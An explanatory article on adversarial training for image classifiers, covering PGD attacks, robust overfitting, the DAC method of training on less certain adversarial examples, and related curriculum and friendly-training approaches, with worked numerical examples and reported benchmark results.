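# Training image classifiers on less certain adversarial examples

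## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and robust overfitting

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers harder to fool. During training, an algorithm slightly alters each image to raise the classifier's error as much as possible, and the classifier learns from the altered image under its original label. The method is among the most effective defences known, but late in training the classifier gets worse at resisting attacks on new images, even as it keeps improving on the images it trains on. Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, argued that overconfidence may be a cause, and that training works better with altered images the classifier is less certain about.

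### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed set. When the classifier is a neural network, its last layer outputs one number for each class. These raw scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. Suppose a network that classifies images as cat, dog or frog receives a photograph of a cat and outputs the logits 4, 2 and 1. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the network predicts "cat". Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the true class. For this photograph the loss is 0.17.

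An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered within a small allowed distance so that a model is likely to misclassify it. If a faint change to the cat photograph moved the logits to 2, 3 and 1, the probability of "cat" would drop to 0.24, the loss would rise to 1.41, and the network would classify the image as "dog". A person might not see the change. An undefended network has almost no resistance to such changes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness* cites a fall in accuracy from about 96% on unaltered images to nearly zero on adversarial ones.

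The allowed distance is called the perturbation budget, ε, and its meaning depends on the distance measure. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance between two images is the largest change to any pixel value. The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, is 8/255, so an attack may change each value by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Under the ℓ2 norm, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and a common budget is 128/255.

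The ℓ2 budget is numerically sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget, but it allows less change when an attack alters every value equally. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so an ℓ2 attack that spread its budget evenly could move each value by only about 2.3 steps, compared with 8 under the ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ2 attack could also move a single value by 128 steps, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

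### Training on the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as two nested optimisation problems. Over a training set of $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} \; L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

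where $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $L$ is the loss and $\delta_i$ is the change to image $i$. The inner maximisation is the attack: hold the weights still and find the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training: choose weights that keep even this worst-case loss low. The attraction of the formula is that it states a guarantee. If the worst-case loss on an image is small enough, no attack within the budget can change the answer for that image.

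Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). (The name is a slight misnomer here, since the attack climbs the loss.) One update reads

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y))\big)$$

The attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves each value by a fixed step α in that direction. If a value has then changed by more than the budget allows, the projection Π moves it back to the limit. The table shows one update for three pixel values, in units of 1/255, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2.

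| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Change so far | +7 | −3 | +1 |
| Gradient of the loss | +0.40 | −0.02 | −1.10 |
| Change after the step | +9 | −5 | −1 |
| Change after projection | +8 | −5 | −1 |
| New value | 108 | 145 | 199 |

Pixel B moves as far as pixel C, although its gradient is 55 times smaller, because only the sign counts. Pixel A overshoots the budget, and the projection brings it back to +8. (Under an ℓ2 budget the projection instead shrinks the whole change until its length fits.)

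PGD-10 applies ten such updates and is the usual attack for training on CIFAR-10. With a step size of 2, the updates can add up to 20, enough to cross the permitted range from one edge to the other. The attack may start from the clean image or from a random point within the budget. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε.

After the attack, the training algorithm updates the weights as in ordinary training, but with the adversarial example in place of the original image. It then attacks the next batch using the updated weights, so the adversarial examples change throughout training. With ten-step attacks, each pass over the data takes roughly eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one.

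To test whether PGD comes close to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, though they conceded that following gradients might miss isolated higher peaks. Their best CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 46% against PGD. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, while clean accuracy is the same share on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy depends on the attack, and harsher tests such as AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks, tend to give lower numbers.

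Two later methods keep this loop and change the loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by distinguishing two ways a classifier can fail under attack: it misclassifies even the clean image, or it classifies the clean image correctly but the image lies within ε of the decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, applies the cross-entropy to the clean image and adds a weighted penalty on the gap between the network's predictions for the clean and adversarial images. Its attack searches for the altered image whose prediction differs most from the clean prediction, without using the label. A larger weight raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, increasing the weight from 1 to 5 changed robust accuracy from 44.7% to 50.6% and clean accuracy from 87.0% to 81.7%.

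Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced MART (Misclassification Aware adveRsarial Training) in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. They found that the images a network misclassifies even before any attack have a large influence on its final robustness, and that for these images the loss the network minimises matters much more than how the attack alters them. MART therefore also penalises the gap between clean and adversarial predictions, but gives the penalty more weight when the network assigns less probability to the image's true class.

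### Datasets and networks

Most of the experiments on less certain adversarial examples use three datasets of 32-by-32 colour images. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, including airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images but 100 classes, so each class has only about 500 and the task is much harder. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of single digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 73,257 digits for training and 26,032 for testing.

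Both networks are residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. This makes deep networks easier to train. PreActResNet-18 has 18 layers and applies normalisation and the nonlinear function before each convolution (hence "pre-activation"). WideResNet-34 has 34 layers with many more channels in each, so it is much larger.

Zhang, Backes and Zhang train both for 200 epochs (passes over the training set). The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, starts at 0.1 and drops by a factor of 10 at epochs 100 and 150. The training attack is PGD-10 with a step size of 2/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 1/255 on SVHN.

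### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, training for longer rarely hurts test accuracy, which usually holds steady or rises slowly even when the network fits its training set perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that longer adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy on the test set, a pattern they named robust overfitting. In their replication of the standard CIFAR-10 experiment, robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8% just after the first drop in the learning rate, at epoch 100. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the robust loss on the training set kept falling.

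Robust overfitting occurred on every dataset tested. The table gives the results as robust accuracy against PGD. "Best" is the highest value at any point in training, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Budget | Best (%) | Final (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8 | 73.6 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
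| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 5.7 |

The ℓ2 drops are smaller on these three datasets. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, continued training of publicly released models led to drops of 22.8 points under ℓ∞ and 31.8 points under ℓ2.

The timing of the decline suggests that the learning-rate drop might cause it, so Rice and colleagues tried gentler schedules. These smoothed the curve but did not remove the decline, and all of them reached a lower peak than the abrupt schedule. Wider networks reached higher robust accuracy, but at every width the final accuracy was still clearly below the best. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalties on large weights or heavier data augmentation, did no better on their own than early stopping, which means keeping the network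 from around the peak.

Much of the apparently substantial advance of TRADES over standard adversarial training came from early stopping. The published robust accuracy for TRADES on CIFAR-10, 56.6%, was measured on an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the network). When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Standard adversarial training, stopped at its own peak, reached 57.7% against the same kind of 20-step attack.

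This is why papers in the area now report robust accuracy at two checkpoints. The best checkpoint is the saved model with the highest robust accuracy during training, and the last checkpoint is the model at the final epoch. Zhang, Backes and Zhang print the two results as "last (best)". Their PGD result for a PreActResNet-18 under standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is 41.51 (49.23), meaning that robust accuracy peaked at 49.23% and finished at 41.51%. A new method can raise the peak or only slow the decline after it. An improvement in the last checkpoint alone is less valuable, since early stopping offers much the same benefit without a new method.

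Choosing the best checkpoint by its test-set performance introduces a bias, but the bias seems to be small. When Rice and colleagues instead used 1,000 held-out training images to decide when to stop, a PreActResNet-18 scored 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint chosen using the test set.

Robust overfitting is still a problem. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a standard recipe, and its robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108 of 200. They compared ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 and found that the later decline was mild for small budgets and worse for large ones. They describe the mechanism behind the decline as an open research problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper on how smooth a robust network has to be, also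 calls robust generalisation "a persistent challenge".

Early stopping avoids the damage from robust overfitting but discards nearly half of a 200-epoch run. A better remedy would make those epochs useful, possibly by changing the adversarial examples used for training. The min-max objective is defined by the permitted image with the highest loss, but PGD only approximates that image. The result depends on the perturbation budget, the number of steps, the loss being maximized and the model weights used to compute it. The designer of a training method can vary all of these, and so has to decide which adversarial examples a model should train on.

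## How certain a model is about an adversarial example

Zhang and colleagues propose choosing training examples by how certain the model is about them. The idea came from comparing the best and last checkpoints from standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They attacked the training and test images with PGD-10, using each checkpoint's own gradients, and recorded the label the checkpoint gave each altered image.

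### Heatmaps of predicted labels

They plotted the labels as heatmaps, which are grids with one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class. The entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is

$$H_{j,k} = \frac{\text{number of class-}j\text{ images that the model labels }k\text{ after the attack}}{\text{number of class-}j\text{ images}}$$

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If a checkpoint labelled 3,500 of the altered cat images "cat" and 900 of them "dog", the cat row would hold 0.70 in the cat column and 0.18 in the dog column. The labels given to the remaining 600 images would determine the other eight entries, and the row would sum to one.

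On the training images, the last checkpoint's predictions concentrated on the true class, while the best checkpoint's spread more widely over the wrong classes. The best checkpoint also had a smaller train-test gap, meaning that its heatmaps for training and test images were more alike.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the concentration on the true class as overconfidence, and they use the train-test gap to explain why it might do harm. Classifiers generally do worse when the test data differ more from the training data. If a model is confident about nearly all the adversarial examples it trains on, its training includes few of the less certain ones it will be tested on. Zhang and colleagues therefore want less certain training examples.

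The heatmaps are weaker evidence for this than they may seem, because they count predicted labels and contain no probabilities. A network that gave "cat" a probability of 0.51 on every altered cat image would produce the same cat row as one that gave it 0.99. Each diagonal entry is the robust accuracy for one class, and since the classes are equally large, the average of the ten entries is the overall robust accuracy. Robust overfitting, whatever its cause, therefore appears in the heatmaps as a last checkpoint with a stronger diagonal on training images and a larger train-test gap. Beyond these accuracies, the heatmaps show which wrong labels the network predicts for each class.

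To reduce each row to one number, Zhang and colleagues compute what they call the label-level variance. For a dataset with $m$ classes it is

$$V_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big(H_{j,k}-\bar H_j\big)^2}$$

where $\bar H_j$ is the mean of the row. The square root makes this a standard deviation, despite the name. Since every row sums to one, the mean for CIFAR-10 is always 0.1, and the measure runs from 0 (the model spreads its labels evenly over all ten classes) to 0.3 (it gives every image in the row the same label).

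If the errors in a row fall evenly on the nine wrong classes, the label-level variance is $(d-0.1)/3$ for any class with a robust accuracy $d$ of at least 0.1. This gives 0.27 at 90% robust accuracy and 0.17 at 60%. If the errors at 60% all went to a single wrong class, the value would be 0.20. The measure therefore mostly reflects robust accuracy, and to a lesser extent how the errors cluster. It also does not depend on which class is correct, so a model that labelled 90% of altered cats "dog" and 10% "cat" would score the same as one that did the reverse.

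The best checkpoint had a lower label-level variance than the last, in line with the heatmaps. But Zhang and colleagues note that the measure is hard to optimise because it describes a whole class at a time. A small change to the weights usually leaves every predicted label unchanged, so the label counts provide no gradient for training. The researchers needed a measure that responds to small changes and applies to single images.

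### Adversarial certainty

Their solution is to use the logits. The adversarial certainty of a network $f_\theta$ on a set $S$ of labelled images is

$$AC_\epsilon(f_\theta) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathrm{Var}\big(F_\theta(x')\big), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(u)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(u_k-\bar u)^2$$

Here $x'$ is the adversarial example that an attack such as PGD makes from the image $x$ within the budget ε. $F_\theta(x')$ is the network's $m$ logits for $x'$, and $\bar u$ is their mean. The score is the variance of these logits, averaged over all the images. When the logits are close together, the variance is low and the network assigns similar probabilities to the classes.

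The formula uses the network both to generate the adversarial examples, through its gradients, and to compute their logits. Changing the weights therefore changes both the examples and the network's response to them. The score also depends on the attack and its budget, so a score measured with PGD-10 at 8/255 is not comparable with one measured using a single-step attack or a smaller budget. The true label affects the score only through the attack, which pushes the image away from that class, because the label does not appear in the variance.

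Zhang and colleagues computed adversarial certainty on the training images, sorted by true class. As with label-level variance, it was lower for the best checkpoint than for the last. This finding is more informative than the heatmaps because logits reflect how strongly a network favours a class. The increase is also expected from longer training, since a network that already classifies an adversarial example correctly can still lower the cross-entropy loss by moving the logits further apart. With three classes and the first one correct, doubling the logits from (4, 1, 1) to (8, 2, 2) reduces the loss from 0.095 to 0.005 and quadruples the variance. Rising certainty might therefore accompany robust overfitting without causing it.

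A classifier is usually called overconfident when its probabilities are higher than its accuracy warrants, for example when it gives its answers an average probability of 0.9 but is right only 70% of the time. Adversarial certainty does not compare probabilities with accuracy. Zhang and colleagues call the last checkpoint overconfident relative to the best checkpoint of the same training run. On the training images, the last checkpoint is more certain than the best one, but it is also right more often.

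Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, analysed a variety of adversarially trained models and found them significantly less overconfident than non-robust models, even on unaltered images. They also found that architectural components such as activation functions and pooling layers strongly influence a network's confidence. A difference in certainty between two architectures may therefore have little to do with robust overfitting, so comparing checkpoints of one network is safer.

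### Testing the measure on three classes

Two more familiar measures of certainty use the probabilities that softmax produces from the logits. The first is the probability of the top class, often called confidence. The second is entropy,

$$\mathcal{H}(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. With three classes the maximum is 1.10. Higher entropy means less certainty, so it runs in the opposite direction to variance and confidence.

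The table compares the measures on five sets of logits for an altered photograph, with the classes in the order cat, dog, frog.

| Logits | Predicted class | Variance | Top probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 1) | cat | 2 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| (2, 0.5, 0.5) | cat | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| (1, 4, 1) | dog | 2 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| (8, 2, 2) | cat | 8 | 0.995 | 0.03 |
| (4, 4, −2) | cat and dog tie | 8 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

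The logits (4, 1, 1) have a mean of 2 and differ from it by 2, −1 and −1, so their variance, the average of the squared differences, is 2. Halving the logits divides the variance by four, to 0.5, but "cat" still has the highest score. Halving all the weights and biases in a network's last layer would likewise halve every logit and reduce adversarial certainty on a fixed set of altered images by 75%, but the network would classify every image as before. Its true robustness would not change, although smaller logits can make a gradient-based attack less effective, and the network can then look more robust than it is.

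Confidence and entropy also depend on scale. Halving the logits (4, 1, 1) lowers the top probability from 0.91 to 0.69 and more than doubles the entropy. But both measures are bounded, while variance grows with the square of the scale and has no upper limit, so a few images with very large logits can dominate the average variance.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) raises a related objection to methods that work directly on logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so different logits can represent the same prediction, and rescaling the logits changes the confidence as a side effect. The paper instead uses entropy and the strength of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible class probabilities. The point about rescaling applies to adversarial certainty, but the point about constants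 does not, because adding a constant to every logit leaves their variance unchanged. For example, (104, 101, 101) and (4, 1, 1) both have a variance of 2.

The variance also depends on the number of classes. If one logit is 3 higher than all the others, the variance is 2 with three classes, 0.81 with ten and 0.09 with a hundred. Adversarial certainty could therefore be lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 because of the formula alone.

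None of the three measures uses the true label, so they give the logits (4, 1, 1) and (1, 4, 1) the same certainty, even though only the first is correct for an altered photograph of a cat if cat is the first class. A training method that only reduced certainty could therefore succeed by making the network useless, since a network that outputs the same logit for every class has an adversarial certainty of zero. Zhang and colleagues want less certain examples from a model that can still classify adversarial examples correctly, so they limit how far the weights may move to lower certainty.

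Variance differs most from the other two measures on the logits (4, 4, −2), which give "frog" almost no probability and split the rest equally between "cat" and "dog". The top probability is only 0.50, and the entropy is almost twice that of (4, 1, 1), so the network is less certain than on (4, 1, 1) by both measures. But the variance is four times that of (4, 1, 1) and equal to that of (8, 2, 2), where the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.995. The low score for "frog" accounts for two-thirds of the variance. Such logits could easily arise in adversarial training, because an attack that pushes a cat photograph towards "dog" may leave it near the boundary between the two classes while the frog score stays low.

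Variance therefore measures how far the network separates all the classes, including those that play no part in the final choice. This is different from certainty about the answer, although the two often go together, as in the first four rows of the table.

### Comparing the measures in training

Zhang and colleagues used their training method, DAC (Decreasing Adversarial Certainty), to test whether these differences matter in practice. DAC first updates the weights to make the network less certain about its adversarial examples, then generates new adversarial examples and trains on those. The first update can use any measure of certainty that has a gradient. They tried variance, confidence and entropy with a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the table gives the resulting networks' robust accuracy against 20-step PGD.

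| Training method | Last checkpoint (%) | Best checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 41.51 | 49.23 |
| DAC with entropy | 44.27 | 51.00 |
| DAC with confidence | 44.40 | 51.14 |
| DAC with variance | 45.55 | 52.20 |

All three versions improved on standard adversarial training at both checkpoints. The entropy version improved least, gaining 2.76 points at the last checkpoint and 1.77 at the best checkpoint, or 68% and 60% of the variance version's gains. Most of the benefit therefore does not depend on using variance, which is reassuring because variance treats cases like (4, 4, −2) oddly.

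Variance beat the other measures by 1.06 to 1.28 points, which Zhang and colleagues give as their main reason for choosing it. They report no error bars for this comparison, but elsewhere in the paper, robust accuracy varied by about 0.2 to 0.3 points over repeated runs. If the spread was similar here, variance's lead is probably larger than the noise between runs, but the difference of 0.13 or 0.14 points between confidence and entropy is too small to rank them.

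With 10,000 test images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The networks were all tested on the same images, so the differences between their scores should be somewhat more reliable than the scores themselves. Still, a one-point lead on one dataset, with one architecture and one kind of attack, is only modest evidence that variance is the best measure in general.

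The lead could also reflect how strongly each measure affects the weights. The gradient of the variance with respect to a logit is $2(u_k-\bar u)/m$, so the pull towards the mean grows as the logit moves away from it. For the top logit, this gradient doubles from 1.33 at (4, 1, 1) to 2.67 at (8, 2, 2). Over the same change, the gradient of the top probability, $p(1-p)$, falls from 0.082 to 0.005, and that of the entropy falls from 0.25 to 0.03. Variance therefore has the strongest effect on the examples the network is most certain about, where the other two measures have almost none.

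That may be a real advantage for a method meant to reduce excessive certainty. But it also means that the same step size produces very different updates under the three measures, so part of variance's lead could come from a step size that happens to suit it. A fairer comparison would tune the step size separately for each measure and repeat every run several times.

DAC lowers certainty by changing the weights while the attack's settings stay the same. Changing the attack would also affect certainty. A stronger attack can make an adversarial example less certain if it stops near the decision boundary, or more certain if it goes well past it. Suppose an unaltered cat photograph has the logits (4, 1, 1). A moderate attack might move them to (2.5, 2.5, 1), which reduces the variance from 2 to 0.5. A stronger attack might move them to (1, 4, 1), which brings the variance back to 2 and makes the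 network confidently classify the photograph as a dog.

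## How strong a training attack should be

The strength of an attack is how far it raises the loss of the model it targets. It depends on the perturbation budget, the number of steps, the step size and the objective, which is the quantity the attack is designed to raise. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) ran several attacks with the same 8/255 budget on a small CIFAR-10 network trained with standard adversarial training. The network's robust accuracy was 48.65% against the single-step fast gradient sign method, 44.39% against PGD-10, 40.02% against PGD-20 and 36.33% against a 30-step version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, whose objective is based on the gap between logits instead of the cross-entropy.

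An attack's strength also depends on the model. When Wang, Ma and colleagues tested the small network on PGD-20 examples made against a different network, it classified 65.60% of them correctly, almost the same as its 66.31% on unaltered images. An attack that is strong against one set of weights can therefore have almost no effect on another. Because the weights change after every training batch, an attack's strength can change during training even if its settings stay the same.

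### Strength and certainty

A stronger attack can lower the classifier's certainty or raise it, as in the earlier cat example. The point where certainty stops falling and starts rising is easiest to see with two classes, because certainty then depends only on the difference between the two logits. The table shows an attack that lowers this difference (true class minus other class) from 3 to −3.

| Logit difference | Probability of true class | Loss | Entropy | Variance of logits |
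|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.19 | 2.25 |

The loss rises all the way down the table, so the attack keeps getting stronger. Certainty falls until the image reaches the decision boundary, where the difference is 0, and then climbs back to its original level. At −3 the network is as certain as it was at the start, but about the wrong class. (With more than two classes the pattern is looser, because the variance also depends on the other classes.)

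Whether a stronger attack would produce less certain training examples therefore depends on which side of the boundary the examples are on. Late in standard adversarial training, the network classifies most altered images correctly and with growing certainty, so a stronger attack would tend to lower its certainty. Early in training, many examples have already crossed the boundary, so a weaker attack would lower its certainty instead.

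### Starting with weak attacks

Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, argued that a network trained against a strong attack from the first epoch overfits to that attack. They defined strength as how close an attack comes to the highest possible loss within a fixed budget, and controlled it with the number of PGD steps, $k$. Each step has size ε/$k$, so more steps give a finer search over the same distance.

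Training proceeds in lessons. In lesson 0 the network trains on unaltered images, in lesson 1 on one-step examples, in lesson 2 on two-step examples, and so on. After each epoch, the algorithm measures the share of held-out images that the network classifies correctly under every attack used so far. When this share has not improved for ten epochs, the algorithm restores the best weights and moves to the next lesson.

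This schedule saved training time but did not make the network more robust, because the network became less accurate against weaker attacks as it trained on stronger ones. Cai and colleagues therefore mixed attack strengths within each batch. In lesson 3, for example, each batch is split equally among unaltered images and images from one-, two- and three-step attacks. At test time, they also rounded every pixel value to one of 16 levels before the image entered the network. They reported that worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 46.18% to 69.27% with both changes.

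The 2019 tests by Wang, Ma and colleagues did not reproduce that score. On the small network, curriculum training scored 40.12% against PGD-20, compared with 40.02% for standard adversarial training. On a much wider network, it scored slightly higher against PGD-20 (46.06% to 45.8%) but much lower against the Carlini–Wagner attack (42.28% to 46.8%). The rounding may explain part of the original gain. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, which can cause gradient-based attacks to fail and make a network look more robust than it is.

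Wang, Ma and colleagues also objected to measuring an attack's strength by its number of steps, since extra steps can overshoot and examples made with the same number of steps vary widely in quality. When they trained with a step size of ε/6, raising the number of steps from 10 to 40 made little difference to robustness. Twelve steps of that size are enough to cross the whole permitted range. Step size mattered more. With 20 steps, step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 gave better results than ε or ε/8.

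Their alternative measures how much room for improvement an attack has left. For an altered image $x'$ made from $x$, with $g$ the gradient of the loss at $x'$, the score is

$$c(x') = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \langle x'-x,\; g\rangle$$

The first term estimates how much the loss would rise if every pixel value moved to its limit in the direction of the gradient, and the second subtracts the part of that rise due to movement the attack has already made. Suppose three pixel values have changed by +8, −5 and −1 (in units of 1/255) under a budget of 8, and the gradient at that point is +0.40, −0.02 and −1.10. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the score is about 0.03. Nearly all of it comes from the third pixel, which has a steep gradient and has barely moved. A score of zero means that, to a first approximation, no small permitted change would raise the loss.

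On PGD-10 examples made from test images, lower scores went with lower accuracy and higher loss. But the score also approaches zero when the gradient is tiny, as it is when a network gives an image's correct class a probability close to one. Such an example counts as well optimised even though its loss is low. The score therefore measures how well an attack has converged, which is not quite the same as how strong it is.

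The training method sets a threshold that starts at 0.5 and falls linearly to zero at epoch 100 of 120. PGD stops altering an image once the image's score drops below the current threshold, or after ten steps. The examples therefore get stronger as training proceeds. An experiment by Wang, Ma and colleagues motivated this approach. They replaced PGD with the fast gradient sign method for the first 20 epochs and found that the final network was more robust.

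The full schedule raised accuracy against PGD-20 from 40.02% to 42.40% on the small network and from 45.8% to 48.70% on the wide one. These gains are now mainly of historical interest. The paper came out before Rice and colleagues described robust overfitting, and it gives only one score per network, so readers cannot tell whether the schedule raised peak accuracy or slowed its decline later in training.

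### Stopping near the boundary

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, adjusted the attack for each image separately. Their method, friendly adversarial training, looks for an altered image that the network misclassifies by a small margin ρ and, among all such images, picks the one with the lowest loss:

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{x'} L(f(x'),y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(f(x'),y)-\min_k L(f(x'),k)\ge\rho$$

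The search covers only images within the budget. With the cross-entropy loss, the left side of the condition is the highest logit minus the true-class logit. In the two-class example, a friendly example with ρ = 0.5 would have a logit difference of −0.5, a true-class probability of 0.38 and an entropy of 0.66. Full-strength PGD might instead push the logit difference for the same image to −3, which gives an entropy of 0.19.

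The method runs PGD and checks the predicted label before each step. Once the label is wrong, the attack takes a set number of extra steps, τ, and stops. With τ = 2 and a maximum of ten steps, an image that the network misclassifies after three steps gets five in total, and one it never misclassifies gets all ten. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) applies the same rule to TRADES, also with two extra steps.

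The argument for stopping attacks early is that strong attacks push images of one class so far into the region of another that it is hard for a network to fit both. Zhang, Xu and colleagues illustrated this by plotting the output of a later layer of a small network for two CIFAR-10 classes. The 20-step PGD examples from the two classes were heavily mixed, while examples from an attack that stopped at the first misclassification were mostly separate. The researchers reported that stopping early gave higher clean accuracy than conventional adversarial training, with competitive robust accuracy, and required less computation because many attacks ended early.

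Friendly training limits the network's certainty only on adversarial examples that it misclassifies. If the network still classifies an image correctly after ten attack steps, the method trains on the same example as standard adversarial training would. Late in training, this happens with most training images, so the attack seldom stops early. The method therefore does little to reduce the overconfidence that Zhang, Backes and Zhang describe, which occurs on examples the network classifies correctly.

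*Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a survey, criticises both curriculum and friendly training for lacking a quantitative criterion of strength. Friendly training does have a clear stopping point, but someone has to tune the number of extra steps.

### Recent alternatives to a stronger attack

Some newer methods keep a cheap attack and change what the network learns from it. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, worked mainly with single-step attacks, which make training much faster but explore the permitted changes poorly. They replaced the usual loss on the adversarial example with an upper bound on it:

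$$L_{\text{QUB}} = L(z) + (z'-z)^{\top}\nabla_z L(z) + \tfrac14\|z'-z\|_2^2$$

Suppose the first class is correct and an attack moves the logits from (3, 0) on the clean image to (1.5, 1.5) on the altered one. The ordinary loss on the altered image is 0.69. The bound on this loss is 0.05 + 0.14 + 1.13, or about 1.32, and most of it comes from the last term, which penalises any change in the logits. A weak attack that leaves the image on the correct side of the boundary can therefore still have a large effect on training. You and Lee found that the new loss made existing fast methods significantly more robust, which they attribute to a smoother loss surface. Because the bound is pessimistic, one version of the method gradually shifts back to the ordinary loss.

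Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked in *Robust Alignment* which images need a strong attack. Some earlier researchers had given images close to the decision boundary more weight in training, while others had reduced their weight or the size of their perturbations. The new experiment used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A correctly classified image counted as a boundary image if an attack with a tenth of the usual budget, 0.8/255, could change its predicted label. Reducing the perturbation of these images to 0.8/255 or to zero had almost no effect on the network's final robustness, though the choice did affect clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbation of all the other images made the network much less robust.

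This result helps explain how friendly training could improve clean accuracy with little loss of robustness, since it shortens the attack most on images near the boundary. The result also suggests that full-strength attacks matter most on images far from the boundary, about which the network is usually more certain. That is compatible with the case for less certain examples, but the experiment varied perturbation size and did not test certainty. Wang, Ye and colleagues then built a method that uses a small, fixed perturbation for boundary images and adds a loss term that encourages consistent predictions.

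### Training on a distribution of examples

All of these methods make one adversarial example at a time from each image. Dong, Yu and colleagues argued in *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations* that a network can overfit to that single example and remain vulnerable to others nearby. Their method, EvoUAD-AT, starts from an ordinary PGD example and searches around it using the network's internal features instead of pixels.

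An intermediate layer of an image classifier outputs a set of feature maps, or channels. The method describes the PGD example by the mean and standard deviation of each channel, and then proceeds as follows:

1. It measures how much these statistics varied over the last five PGD steps, which sets the scale of the search.
2. It draws eight random variations of the statistics and converts each into an altered set of features.
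3. It passes these through the rest of the network and ranks them by how far the prediction differs from a reference prediction. The reference comes from a version of the clean image that the method has adjusted slightly to lower its loss.
4. It trains the network on the top two, and uses the top four to update the distribution from which it will draw the next time it meets the image.

The paper describes this as modelling uncertainty, but "uncertainty" here means the spread of the features. The selection favours the largest disagreement with the reference, rather than examples that the network is uncertain about, so it is closer to a way of strengthening the attack. In the two-class example, it could well choose −3 over 0. Dong and colleagues also note that the altered features need not match any image within the perturbation budget. The network may therefore train on features that no permitted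 attack could produce.

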